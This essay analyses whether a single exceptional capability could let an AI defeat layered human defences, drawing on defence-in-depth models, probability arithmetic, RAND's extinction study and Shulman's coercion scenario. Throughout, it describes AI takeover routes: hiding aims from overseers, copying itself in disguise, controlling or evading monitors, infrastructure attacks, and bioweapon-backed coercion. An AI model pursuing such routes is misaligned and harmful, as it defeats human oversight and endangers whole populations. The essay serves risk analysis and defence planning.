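# Could a single capability let an AI system defeat layered human defences?

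## What are layered defences, and what would it mean for an AI to defeat them?

A layered defence, which engineers also call defence in depth, is a set of imperfect safeguards arranged so that a threat must get past all of them before it does serious harm. Nuclear plants and hospitals depend on this approach. AI developers and safety researchers have applied it to dangerous AI systems because no single safeguard they know of is reliable enough.

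Suppose an AI system can break into almost any computer but does everything else, including planning and persuading, about as well as a competent person. Its developer monitors it. The firms it attacks employ security teams, laboratories and arsenals have locks and guards, and officials can cut connections once they notice something wrong. Could hacking skill alone get the system past all these defences, and how much skill would it need? The same questions apply to an AI that is exceptional only at manipulating people, only at planning or only at science. They are questions about ability. Whether an AI would want to seize control, or whether a person would tell it to, is a separate dispute.

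### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of a layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), whose article *Human error*, on accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others depend on people, such as pilots and control room operators, or on procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

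Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and broken rules. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in without noticing, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. They can lie dormant for years. Active failures are hard to foresee, but people can find and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong.

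How much protection stacked layers give depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, which is worse than the single safeguard's 1%.

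An AI opponent makes it less safe to assume that layers fail independently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes holes that open and close at random, and notes that the model emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. A capable AI could search for holes, wait for them to line up, or make new ones. In Reason's own example of Chernobyl, one group of operators opened holes in several layers by switching off successive safety systems. An AI that could persuade operators to do this, or send the commands itself, would not have to rely on holes lining up by chance.

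Defenders can adapt too. Reason counted people's ability to adjust to changing events among a system's most important safeguards, and a security team that has spotted an intruder will start closing holes. The Swiss cheese model is therefore a good guide to why layers help, but not to how much they help when both sides are adapting.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort defences by the stage at which they act. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all. Response keeps a catastrophe from growing to a global scale. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending the species, for example because some people live in isolation or have several years' worth of stored food. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then

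p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has begun, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, p comes to 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves p, so it makes sense to spend effort wherever a halving is cheapest, and with a large enough budget that usually means spending on all three.

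Both g and e are conditional probabilities. An AI that has got past prevention has already shown some skill, and the same skill may help it against the response, so its g could be much higher than that of an ordinary accident. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between the layers, so their framework does not give the size of this effect. They do class an AI that kills people to prevent interference as an "agency risk", meaning that a deliberate actor is trying to reach everybody. Unlike an asteroid, such an actor can anticipate where survivors will hide and plan for it.

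AI researchers use a similar division with different terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) groups the field into risk assessment, development, control after deployment, and societal resilience. Resilience became a separate heading in 2026, after a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. It covers monitoring, hardening and incident response, so it is much broader than the survival of a remnant.

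### The layers that stand in an AI's way

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, divide society's protections into defences for particular domains, AI safety and policy, and support for human decision-makers. In more detail, the main layers are these:

- Developers' safeguards and monitoring. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run tools that detect harmful outputs or attempts to get round the safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes such measures in training, in deployment and afterwards. This layer is thin for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.
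- Computer security. Defenders look for vulnerabilities and try to patch them before attackers use them, above all in critical infrastructure.
- Biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, and developers can filter weapons-relevant material out of the data they train on.
- Protection of public information. Detection tools, watermarks and metadata standards help people recognise AI-made content. Casper and Mindermann, who discuss these tools mainly for abusive images, see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacle.
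- Physical security. Guards, locks and barriers protect power stations, laboratories and weapons, and some equipment needs a person on the spot to operate it.
- Human decision-makers. Somebody has to notice a warning, understand it and act on it in time.

Barten and Martin use an invented AI, LogiCore-7, to illustrate how the layers might work together. LogiCore-7 manages logistics for a group of technology companies, and it passes its developers' safety tests despite a hidden flaw in its objective. Once deployed, it plants copies of itself in neighbouring systems, disguised as backup measures, and exploits small weaknesses in warehouse control systems. Routine checks miss this, but cybersecurity tools and wider monitoring pick up the pattern. A crisis centre uses other AI tools to piece the alerts together, and human operators shut LogiCore-7 down.

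The story illustrates the idea, but its ending is invented, so it isn't evidence that layered defences would work. LogiCore-7 hacks competently but leaves traces, and a much better hacker might leave none. Barten and Martin themselves doubt that the layers would always hold, arguing that an attacker who wins in a single domain sufficient for takeover breaks the whole defence.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

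Whether an AI has "defeated" the defences depends on what happens afterwards, and discussions of AI risk often run four outcomes together.

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Takeover goes further, because an AI gains control over humanity and people cannot reverse it. Extinction means that everyone dies, or that the survivors can never recover and the species dies out later.

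Each of these can happen without some of the others. A virus designed with AI help could kill fifty million people while every AI system kept obeying its operators. A program that copied itself from server to server might be impossible to recall yet do little damage. Sotala sketches a route to domination that need not involve any deaths, in which a company follows the advice of its strategy AI, grows too powerful for society to stop, and becomes the dominant world power with the AI in effective control.

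A catastrophe can also fall far short of extinction. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) finds ample reason to prevent nuclear war and pandemics but says it is unclear how plausibly either could cause extinction. Evidence that an AI could cause a terrible pandemic is therefore not yet evidence that it could cause human extinction.

Loss of control is the hardest of the four terms to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions and found that they disagree even on whether people could regain control afterwards. They propose three degrees. "Deviation" is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and their example is human extinction. The strict category therefore combines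 permanent loss of control with extinction, and the two are worth separating when assessing what a particular skill could achieve.

Two further terms describe the size of an AI's lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for the AI to achieve complete world domination. Sotala added the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He wanted the weaker term because an AI might try to take over too early, perhaps for fear that a rival AI would move first, and fail, but still kill hundreds of millions of people.

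The claim that one capability is "enough" means little unless it specifies the outcome. An AI defeats a layered defence completely only if it achieves takeover. If it causes a catastrophe that people then contain, it has defeated prevention and perhaps much of the response, but some layers have held.

### Capability and access

A capability is something an AI can do. Access, in the broad sense, is what people have connected it to and let it do there. Bengio and colleagues treat the two as separate conditions for loss of control, alongside a propensity to use the capability harmfully. They divide this broad access into criticality (how important the connected systems are), access in a narrower sense (the AI's channels to the world, such as an internet connection) and permissions (what it may do, such as run code or move money). Access to cloud computing gives a system opportunities that a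 customer service chatbot lacks, such as starting new machines or copying out its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

An AI with enough access may need hardly any skill to cause a disaster. Sotala points out that a person authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. If a government gave a mediocre AI that authority and disaster followed, that would reflect the government's decision more than the AI's capability. To test a single capability fairly, we have to start the AI off with the access such systems ordinarily have, then ask what it could gain from there.

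Ordinary access is growing, though. Casper and Mindermann report that the deployment of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little oversight, has risen sharply since 2025, and that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI within their companies. An AI used for oversight starts inside one of the layers.

Some capabilities also help an AI gain access. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more resources and permissions, and a skilled hacker can take both without anyone granting them. Restricting access is a real defence against an AI that is brilliant at chemistry, but an AI that is brilliant at hacking or manipulation would make those restrictions one of its first targets.

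### Bostrom's six skills

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed the skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each is for:

- Intelligence amplification: improving its own intelligence.
- Strategizing: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: escaping human control, winning support and getting people to do what it wants.
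- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again escaping human control.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: making money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom calls these "superpowers", and he counts a skill as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. For hacking, that would mean outdoing every intelligence agency, security firm and criminal group put together. A lesser skill might still be dangerous because, as Sotala argues, the level of skill an AI needs depends on the defences it meets.

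Bostrom's takeover scenario also depends on more than one skill, though his list might suggest otherwise. Researchers build an AI that gets steadily better at improving itself, until it does most of the improving. It perhaps acquires every superpower it lacked, prepares in secret while seeming cooperative, and only then acts openly. Intelligence amplification comes first and lets the AI gain the other skills, so it is exceptional at many things by the time it meets determined resistance. Bostrom does say that some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, but he is describing a patient, well-coordinated agent with no opponents, and an AI facing layered defences would have opponents. Bengio and colleagues, who do assume resistance, expect that an AI would have to combine several capabilities over long periods in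 real-world conditions, though they add that experts disagree about which capabilities it would need and at what level.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to a more basic step in Bostrom's reasoning, from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormously more power than other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligent machine might have no more power over people than an elephant has over mice. The comparison is inconclusive because elephants have never tried to rule mice. But Davis identified the step that most needs evidence, since a machine could be far better than people at some task and still fail to get its way against people who have noticed and are fighting back.

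## Does one decisive capability defeat every layer?

In most layered defences, a strong layer makes up for a weak one. Barten and Martin recommend such a defence against AI, but they also describe how it could fail. If an attacker can win in a single domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, the attacker defeats the whole defence, however good the other layers are. They call this the single domain theorem.

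In one example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. If these steps would be enough for takeover, the defenders have to interrupt one of them. Screening DNA orders would not help, because the AI never orders any DNA.

The candidate domains they name are agency (pursuing goals independently), long-term planning, manipulation, programming and hacking, and creating new science and technology. They say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in any of them. Their only example of a capability that would plausibly be enough is making an extremely deadly bioweapon.

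### Why the theorem is true, and what it leaves open

The theorem is true by definition. Victory in a domain is "sufficient for takeover" only if the remaining layers would not prevent the takeover. The conclusion that an AI which wins in such a domain takes over therefore requires no evidence about computers, viruses or armies.

Whether any such domain exists is a separate and much harder question. To show that winning in computer security is enough, for example, someone would have to show that an AI in control of the world's computers could also overcome the guards at physical sites, the officials who can disconnect networks, and the people who would carry on without computers. That requires working through the other layers one by one, which the theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

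The theorem is still a useful warning against judging a defence by its average. A country with superb computer security and hardly any biosecurity is poorly protected against an AI that can design biological viruses, even if its defences are moderate on average. Any given attack bypasses most of the layers listed in the previous section, so what matters is how many layers are on the path the attacker takes.

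Barten and Martin also use "domain" in two senses. When they discuss defences, domains are fields in which attackers and defenders meet, such as biology, computer security, public information and physical security. But most of their candidates for a decisive domain are skills, such as long-term planning. Planning is not a field in which defenders could lose, so a brilliant planner would have to use its plans to obtain weapons, money or software and win with those in another field.

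Their own illustration requires skills from several fields. Escaping probably takes hacking, getting copied takes persuasion, and the final threat has to be credible. The claim worth testing is that one capability could still be decisive, if it were so strong that competent but unexceptional ability would be enough for every other step.

### Slow accumulation and the early "blitz"

Barten and Martin describe two ways a takeover might happen. In the slow version, the AI works its way into the economy, and perhaps into governments and armed forces, which come to depend on it while it hides its aims. It uses this position to gain control of resources and manufacturing, for instance by directing the construction of automated factories. Once entrenched, it attacks, perhaps with tailored biological agents or huge numbers of autonomous robots, while disabling what remains of human military command.

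The "blitz" starts inside the laboratory, during development or shortly afterwards. The AI may be superhuman at hacking, or just very fast, but it plans only about as well as a person. It might attack power, finance and communications, sabotage physical systems such as nuclear reactors through their control software, try to direct the synthesis of known pathogens, or blackmail people on a massive scale. It would aim to cause enough chaos to survive and gather resources, partly by paying or blackmailing people to build robots. Barten and Martin accept that this would be unlikely to succeed, but they think an AI might try it anyway if it expected to be shut down, had some goal short of world takeover, or overrated its chances.

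The slow version is poor evidence for a single decisive capability, since the AI has to deceive its overseers, run large parts of an economy and develop weapons, all well and for a long time. The blitz comes much closer to depending on a single capability, because one or two exceptional skills cause most of the damage. That scenario is weakest after the attack, when everybody knows that something is wrong and an AI with ordinary planning ability has to take control amid the collapse. Barten and Martin say little about this stage beyond the hired or blackmailed robot builders. Skill at crashing a power grid may not help much with ruling the people who depended on it.

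### The arithmetic of layers and paths

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose an attack path runs through n layers that fail independently, with probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on. The path succeeds only if every layer fails:

P = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

An attacker with k independent paths needs only one of them to work, so its overall chance is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a takeover attempt, so the numbers below are only illustrations. They assume a path through four equally good layers.

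| Chance that each layer fails | Chance that the path succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |

If an AI attacker can choose from five domains with four layers each, and each layer fails 10% of the time, at least one of the five paths succeeds in about one of every 2,000 attempts. If the AI becomes so good in one domain that each layer there fails 90% of the time, that path alone succeeds about 66% of the time, and the other four add almost nothing. The single domain theorem describes this situation.

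In this model, a specialist can do better than a generalist. A generalist that makes every layer in all five domains fail half the time succeeds in about 28% of cases, compared with 66% for the specialist. The model somewhat understates the generalist's chances, though, because a real one could switch between skills and use whichever suited the next layer.

The step from 10% to 90% assumes that the skill weakens every layer on the path. Suppose a hacker always gets through three layers, but the fourth is a guard with a physical key. Hacking does not help against the guard, who still fails 10% of the time, so the attack succeeds 10% of the time however good the hacking gets. A layer that the skill does not affect therefore limits what the skill can achieve, which is the best reason to doubt that a narrow capability would be decisive, and also a reason to build layers that have little in common.

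The table also shows that an AI's overall chance of success stays low until each layer's failure rate is high, then rises quickly. An AI that has raised each layer's failure rate from 10% to 50% is still stopped about fifteen times in sixteen. To reach even odds, it needs about 84% at each layer. A record of failed attempts by weaker systems would therefore be weak evidence about a somewhat stronger one.

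Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, arrive at the same figures with different layers. Humanity survives if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, if people ban the research, if the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 90% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 1 in 10,000. If each has only a 10% chance, it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the first set of figures unreasonably confident.

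They estimate the chance that each layer holds if all the earlier ones have failed. Using these conditional probabilities makes the multiplication correct even when the layers depend on each other, but such probabilities are harder to guess. Only the last of their four layers concerns what people could do against a powerful, hostile AI that already exists, so their totals cover more than whether a single capability would be enough.

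### When layers fail together

The assumption that the layers fail independently is the one most likely to be wrong. Suppose that a shared weakness opens all four layers at once in 5% of attacks, and that in the rest each layer fails independently 10% of the time. The attacker then succeeds with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5%, which is 500 times the figure for independent layers. Adding ten more layers with the same weakness would leave it at about 5%.

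Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single weakness makes several layers fail together. The weakness might be an administrator whose account controls several systems, or an AI model that a company uses to write its software, test it and watch for intruders. Finding such a weakness may be the easiest way for a narrowly skilled AI to defeat layered defences, since it would not need to be highly skilled at defeating each layer separately.

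There is good evidence that software has this problem. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

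Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, running each on a million random inputs. They too found substantial common failures, many of them where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote. Nogueira and colleagues compared twelve models on 224 programming problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

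Overlapping layers are therefore worth having, though they help less than the multiplication suggests. But the low rate of 131 failures in a million came from inputs that Ron and colleagues chose at random. An attacker that understood where the specification was ambiguous could choose inputs on which all the versions fail, which might push the failure rate close to 100%.

Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods for making AI systems safe. They judge which of seven conditions could make each of seven methods fail. The three cheapest methods train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, or under the supervision of a weaker model. These three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if the model learned early on to fake good behaviour, or if checking an answer were about as hard as producing it.

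One of the seven conditions is an extreme or sudden jump in AI capabilities, which Dung and Mai think could cause at least four of the methods to fail, including the three cheapest. A decisive capability might well arrive as such a jump, so the same jump that makes an AI dangerous might also weaken several of its developer's safeguards.

Dung and Mai also find combinations that overlap much less. One pairs debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, with editing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Together, these methods avoid most of the seven conditions. The analysis rests on Dung and Mai's own judgement, which they call highly exploratory, and it covers only methods for designing and training models, not monitoring, governance or outside defences such as biosecurity. Those other layers probably have less in common with the methods they studied,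 although people may increasingly run them with similar AI models.

A layer can also fail because another one has, so a defence that seems to have four layers may really have two or three. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) considers the four layers in *AI Survival Stories*. If each independently has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. But people will probably use AI to oversee AI, and an overseer with bad goals is useless. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on aligned AI, oversight holds only 25% of the time once alignment has failed, and the chance of destruction rises to about 9.4%. If a third of oversight's chance of success depends on alignment and another third on a research ban, the chance of destruction is 10.4%.

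The count of layers can also be too low. Grossi notes that one additional layer with a 50% chance of holding would halve the 6.25%, and that four such layers would reduce it to 0.39%. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their estimate is an upper bound because they may have missed some ways humanity could survive, though they doubt they have missed much. I would not put much weight on any of these totals. The method is more useful for identifying which layers depend on each other than for estimating the chance of disaster.

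### One success, or a whole chain of them?

Barten and Martin believe that attackers have often had the advantage historically, because defenders must secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker that makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might make that many attempts quickly. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that every safeguard relies on people and devices that sometimes fail, and that small risks add up over long periods unless they are perfectly correlated.

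*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) argues that an attacker with one decisive capability can still be stopped at another stage. It divides an intrusion into seven stages: the attacker studies the target, builds a malicious payload, delivers it, triggers it, installs a lasting foothold, opens a channel for remote control, and finally carries out its aim. The attacker must complete all seven, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one. In one example, an attacker uses a previously unknown, unpatched software flaw, but the defenders recognise other parts of the operation and block the delivery. They then study the failed attempt and add defences at more stages, which makes each repeated attempt a little easier to detect. The paper concludes that attackers have no inherent advantage.

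Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argues that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start a response, and that the more systems the intruder enters, the more likely somebody is to notice. This is a problem for an AI attempting takeover, because it has to affect a very large number of systems and people. But as Bejtlich says, detection depends on how much the defenders can see, and security teams often do not control that.

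The two arguments are compatible. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes disasters that require several conditions together from those that any one of several conditions can cause, and notes that real disasters can mix the two. Takeover is a mixture because the attacker needs only one path but has to complete every step on it.

What decides between them is the cost of a failed attempt. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure carries a chance d that the defenders find the attacker and stop it for good. With no limit on the number of tries, the chance that it ever succeeds is

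p / (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of being caught, the attacker has only about a 1% chance of succeeding before being caught. If the chance of being caught is also 1 in 10,000, that rises to about 50%. The 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts therefore holds only for an attacker that can fail thousands of times without consequences. That may be true of guessing passwords on a poorly monitored system, but it isn't true of trying to seize a weapon.

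A decisive capability could change these numbers in the AI's favour. If defenders have a 10% chance of stopping an intruder at each of the seven stages, the intruder gets through all seven 48% of the time. If an AI's skill cuts that chance to 1%, it succeeds 93% of the time. In Hutchins and colleagues' account, defenders also benefit when attackers reuse tools to save money, but an AI that could write new tools cheaply for every attempt would have less reason to reuse them. Detection only starts a response. That response ends the attempt if the AI runs on a few known machines, but perhaps not if the AI has already copied itself widely.

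LogiCore-7, the invented AI from the previous section, is an intruder that a later layer catches. Barten and Martin describe it as an advanced planner and a sophisticated programmer that can persuade people to act against their own interests, which covers three of their candidate domains. Its defeat doesn't contradict the theorem, because LogiCore-7 never wins outright in any domain. But the outcome depends on LogiCore-7 not controlling the monitors and never trying to persuade the people about to shut it down. If either detail changed, the story could easily end differently.

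### Do defenders lose because they obey the law?

Barten and Martin's last argument is that defensive AI systems, which they expect to be necessary against very capable attackers, would be fundamentally more constrained than hostile ones. A defensive AI has to stay within the law because the people or organisations using it are liable for what it does. A hostile AI can break into servers, spend stolen money, hire people and take resources without permission.

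Giving the defensive AI official powers would help only partly, because each kind of organisation Barten and Martin consider has its own limits. A private security company can do little outside its clients' own systems. Police can act only within their territory and only after somebody has broken a law. An army or a secret service has more freedom abroad, but its operations could start a war. Governments could pass more permissive laws, but these might be unpopular and would create new dangers.

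But they also list advantages that a lawful defender can have and an outlaw may lack: money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. These advantages are considerable. Criminals have always been free to ignore the law, but in most places they do not control the government. Barten and Martin therefore conclude that attack beats defence if the attacker's advantages outweigh the defender's and the difference is decisive, but they do not show that it is.

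The asymmetry also works partly against the attacker. Breaking into a bank gives an AI money, but it also gives the police a legal reason to act and leaves traces. Lawbreaking helps most when it stays hidden or happens too fast for courts and officials to respond, so the AI needs stealth or speed as well as a willingness to break rules.

The harder case is an AI that breaks no law. Barten and Martin suggest that an AI might take over only by manipulating people, and an AI police force would then have no grounds to stop it. The AI's owner might also want it to take over, or might not believe it was dangerous. Without the owner's permission, other people could not lawfully switch it off until it had committed an offence, even if they had detected everything it was doing.

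## Must the AI kill everyone, or only make people give in?

An AI that could not kill everyone might still take over by frightening governments into obeying it. A single skill could therefore have to be much more powerful to cause extinction than to allow a takeover.

### What it would take to kill everyone

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they doubted the value of forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. Instead, they analysed how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens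 or climate change to kill every human being. They did not ask whether an AI would try, and they counted only complete extinction.

RAND concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. If an AI fired them all at the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the RAND report at length, lists three ways an AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government could give the AI a part in launch decisions, the AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could break into the control systems if safeguards weakened. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

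Other researchers are less sure that humanity would survive a nuclear war. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (October 2026) reported on a Lancet study that names nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as dangers that could end humanity this century. Both remain unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). RAND also expects an all-out nuclear war to be cataclysmic, so the disagreement is about whether anyone would survive.

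RAND took pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 8,000 of eight billion people alive, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but that some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. They could not rule out extinction by this route, but they could not determine whether it was likely.

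The report found that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move as far as the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear what an AI would contribute.

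So the hypothesis did not fully hold up, although Vermeer still thinks extinction would be very hard to cause. Considering each threat separately may make extinction look harder to cause than it is. The report acknowledges that a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if somebody fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors had gathered, and that a small group of survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

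### The four requirements

RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need four things together to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over key physical systems, such as the means to launch missiles or manufacture chemicals;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice what is happening;
- the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

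They expected an extinction attempt to fail if any of the four were missing. One of the four, the objective, is a motive and the other three are abilities, so on this account no single capability is enough for extinction. Vermeer does think someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

One exceptional skill could supply more than one of these abilities. An AI that excelled at hacking could seize physical systems and hide the traces, while one that excelled at manipulation could persuade people to connect it to those systems and keep quiet. Neither skill would keep a power station running after its operators had died. In one RAND scenario, an AI sends drones to spray a virus over populated areas. The researchers expect that once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI depended on would almost certainly shut down. The attack would then stop before it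 reached the isolated survivors.

That argument works less well for the greenhouse gases. According to The Sociable, the report's list for that scenario contains only large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective. An AI that had released enough gas would not have to outlive its victims, because the gas would go on heating the planet without it. The difficulty would come earlier, in hiding the purpose of an enormous chemical industry from its workers and from international monitors.

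### Rotterdam and the missing army

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had chosen the wrong threshold. People seldom seize power by killing all their subjects. In May 1940, German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people (roughly 0.01%), and the country surrendered. The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time, if that was its goal.

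The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. This is fair, because failing to find a fourth method is weak evidence of what a much better scientist might find. But the point about control matters more here. If people surrender, they can go on repairing the power lines, so the AI does not need to manage without them, which is the requirement a narrowly skilled AI would find hardest to meet.

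Rotterdam does not show that killing 0.01% of a population would be enough for an AI, however. German troops had invaded four days before the bombing, had broken through most of the country's defences, and were fighting in the city. The bombing, and the threat to do the same to Utrecht, persuaded Dutch commanders to end a battle they were losing. The 1,150 deaths do not include the soldiers who had died in that battle. Britain was bombed but not invaded. German air raids in 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 civilians there, close to 0.1% of the population and several times the Dutch proportion, and Britain did not surrender.

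The army also mattered after the surrender. Soldiers could occupy ministries, arrest people who disobeyed and guard the railways. An AI that exists only as software has nobody to do this, so it would need to recruit people or take over machines. The Observatory suggests that it could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people. Machines may become a serious alternative. RAND warns in a separate paper that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. The AI could then occupy a country much as an army does, but only if people had already built and deployed the robots.

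### Bargaining like a nuclear power

The researcher Carl Shulman made a more detailed case for coercion in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. His scenario begins with AI systems that have already taken over the computers meant to control them. People could still destroy the server farms, so the AIs need a way to prevent that.

Shulman's answer is a biological weapon, because it depends less on heavy equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. Making a pathogen mostly takes scientific skill, whereas a nuclear programme needs uranium mines and centrifuges. If an AI could kill most of the people in the world, it would have the kind of leverage over governments that the superpowers have over each other. A government that discovered the AI was misbehaving would have to decide whether to bomb the data centres, knowing that most of its citizens might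 die in retaliation. Shulman points out that negotiating with such an opponent is very different from dealing with a criminal or a disobedient employee.

He writes, "On its own, this isn't enough to takeover everything". The threat would deter many countermeasures, and the AI would use the time to build robots and factories that could run without humans. So the pathogen alone would give the AI what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, but takeover would come later and would also depend on engineering and manufacturing.

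Shulman also gives the AI other kinds of leverage. It could offer its technology to countries that had fallen behind in AI, in exchange for factories and server farms. It could hack systems to locate individual leaders and then threaten them. It could also gather human allies, as small bands of Spanish conquistadors did when they overthrew the Aztec empire with armies made up mostly of local people, whom they later subjugated. Shulman says that none of these tools is a magic weapon and that the AI would use them together. This makes the takeover he describes more plausible, but it weakens the scenario as a case for a single decisive capability. The conquistadors could also fight beside their allies in person, which software can't do.

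### A threat and a promise

To coerce people, an AI would have to convince them that it could carry out its threat, that it would do so if they resisted, and that it would hold back if they obeyed. The last condition matters because people who expect to die whatever they do have no reason to give in.

A little algebra shows how the threat and the promise work together. Let q be the chance that resisting gets people killed, and r the chance that the AI kills them even if they obey. Let s be how bad life under the AI would be, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as death). Obeying is the better choice only if

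q > r + (1 − r)s

Suppose s is 0.5. If people think there is a 10% chance that the AI will kill them anyway, they should give in once resistance looks more than 55% likely to be fatal. If they think that chance is 50%, the threshold rises to 75%. An AI that people don't trust therefore has to make resistance look much more likely to be fatal.

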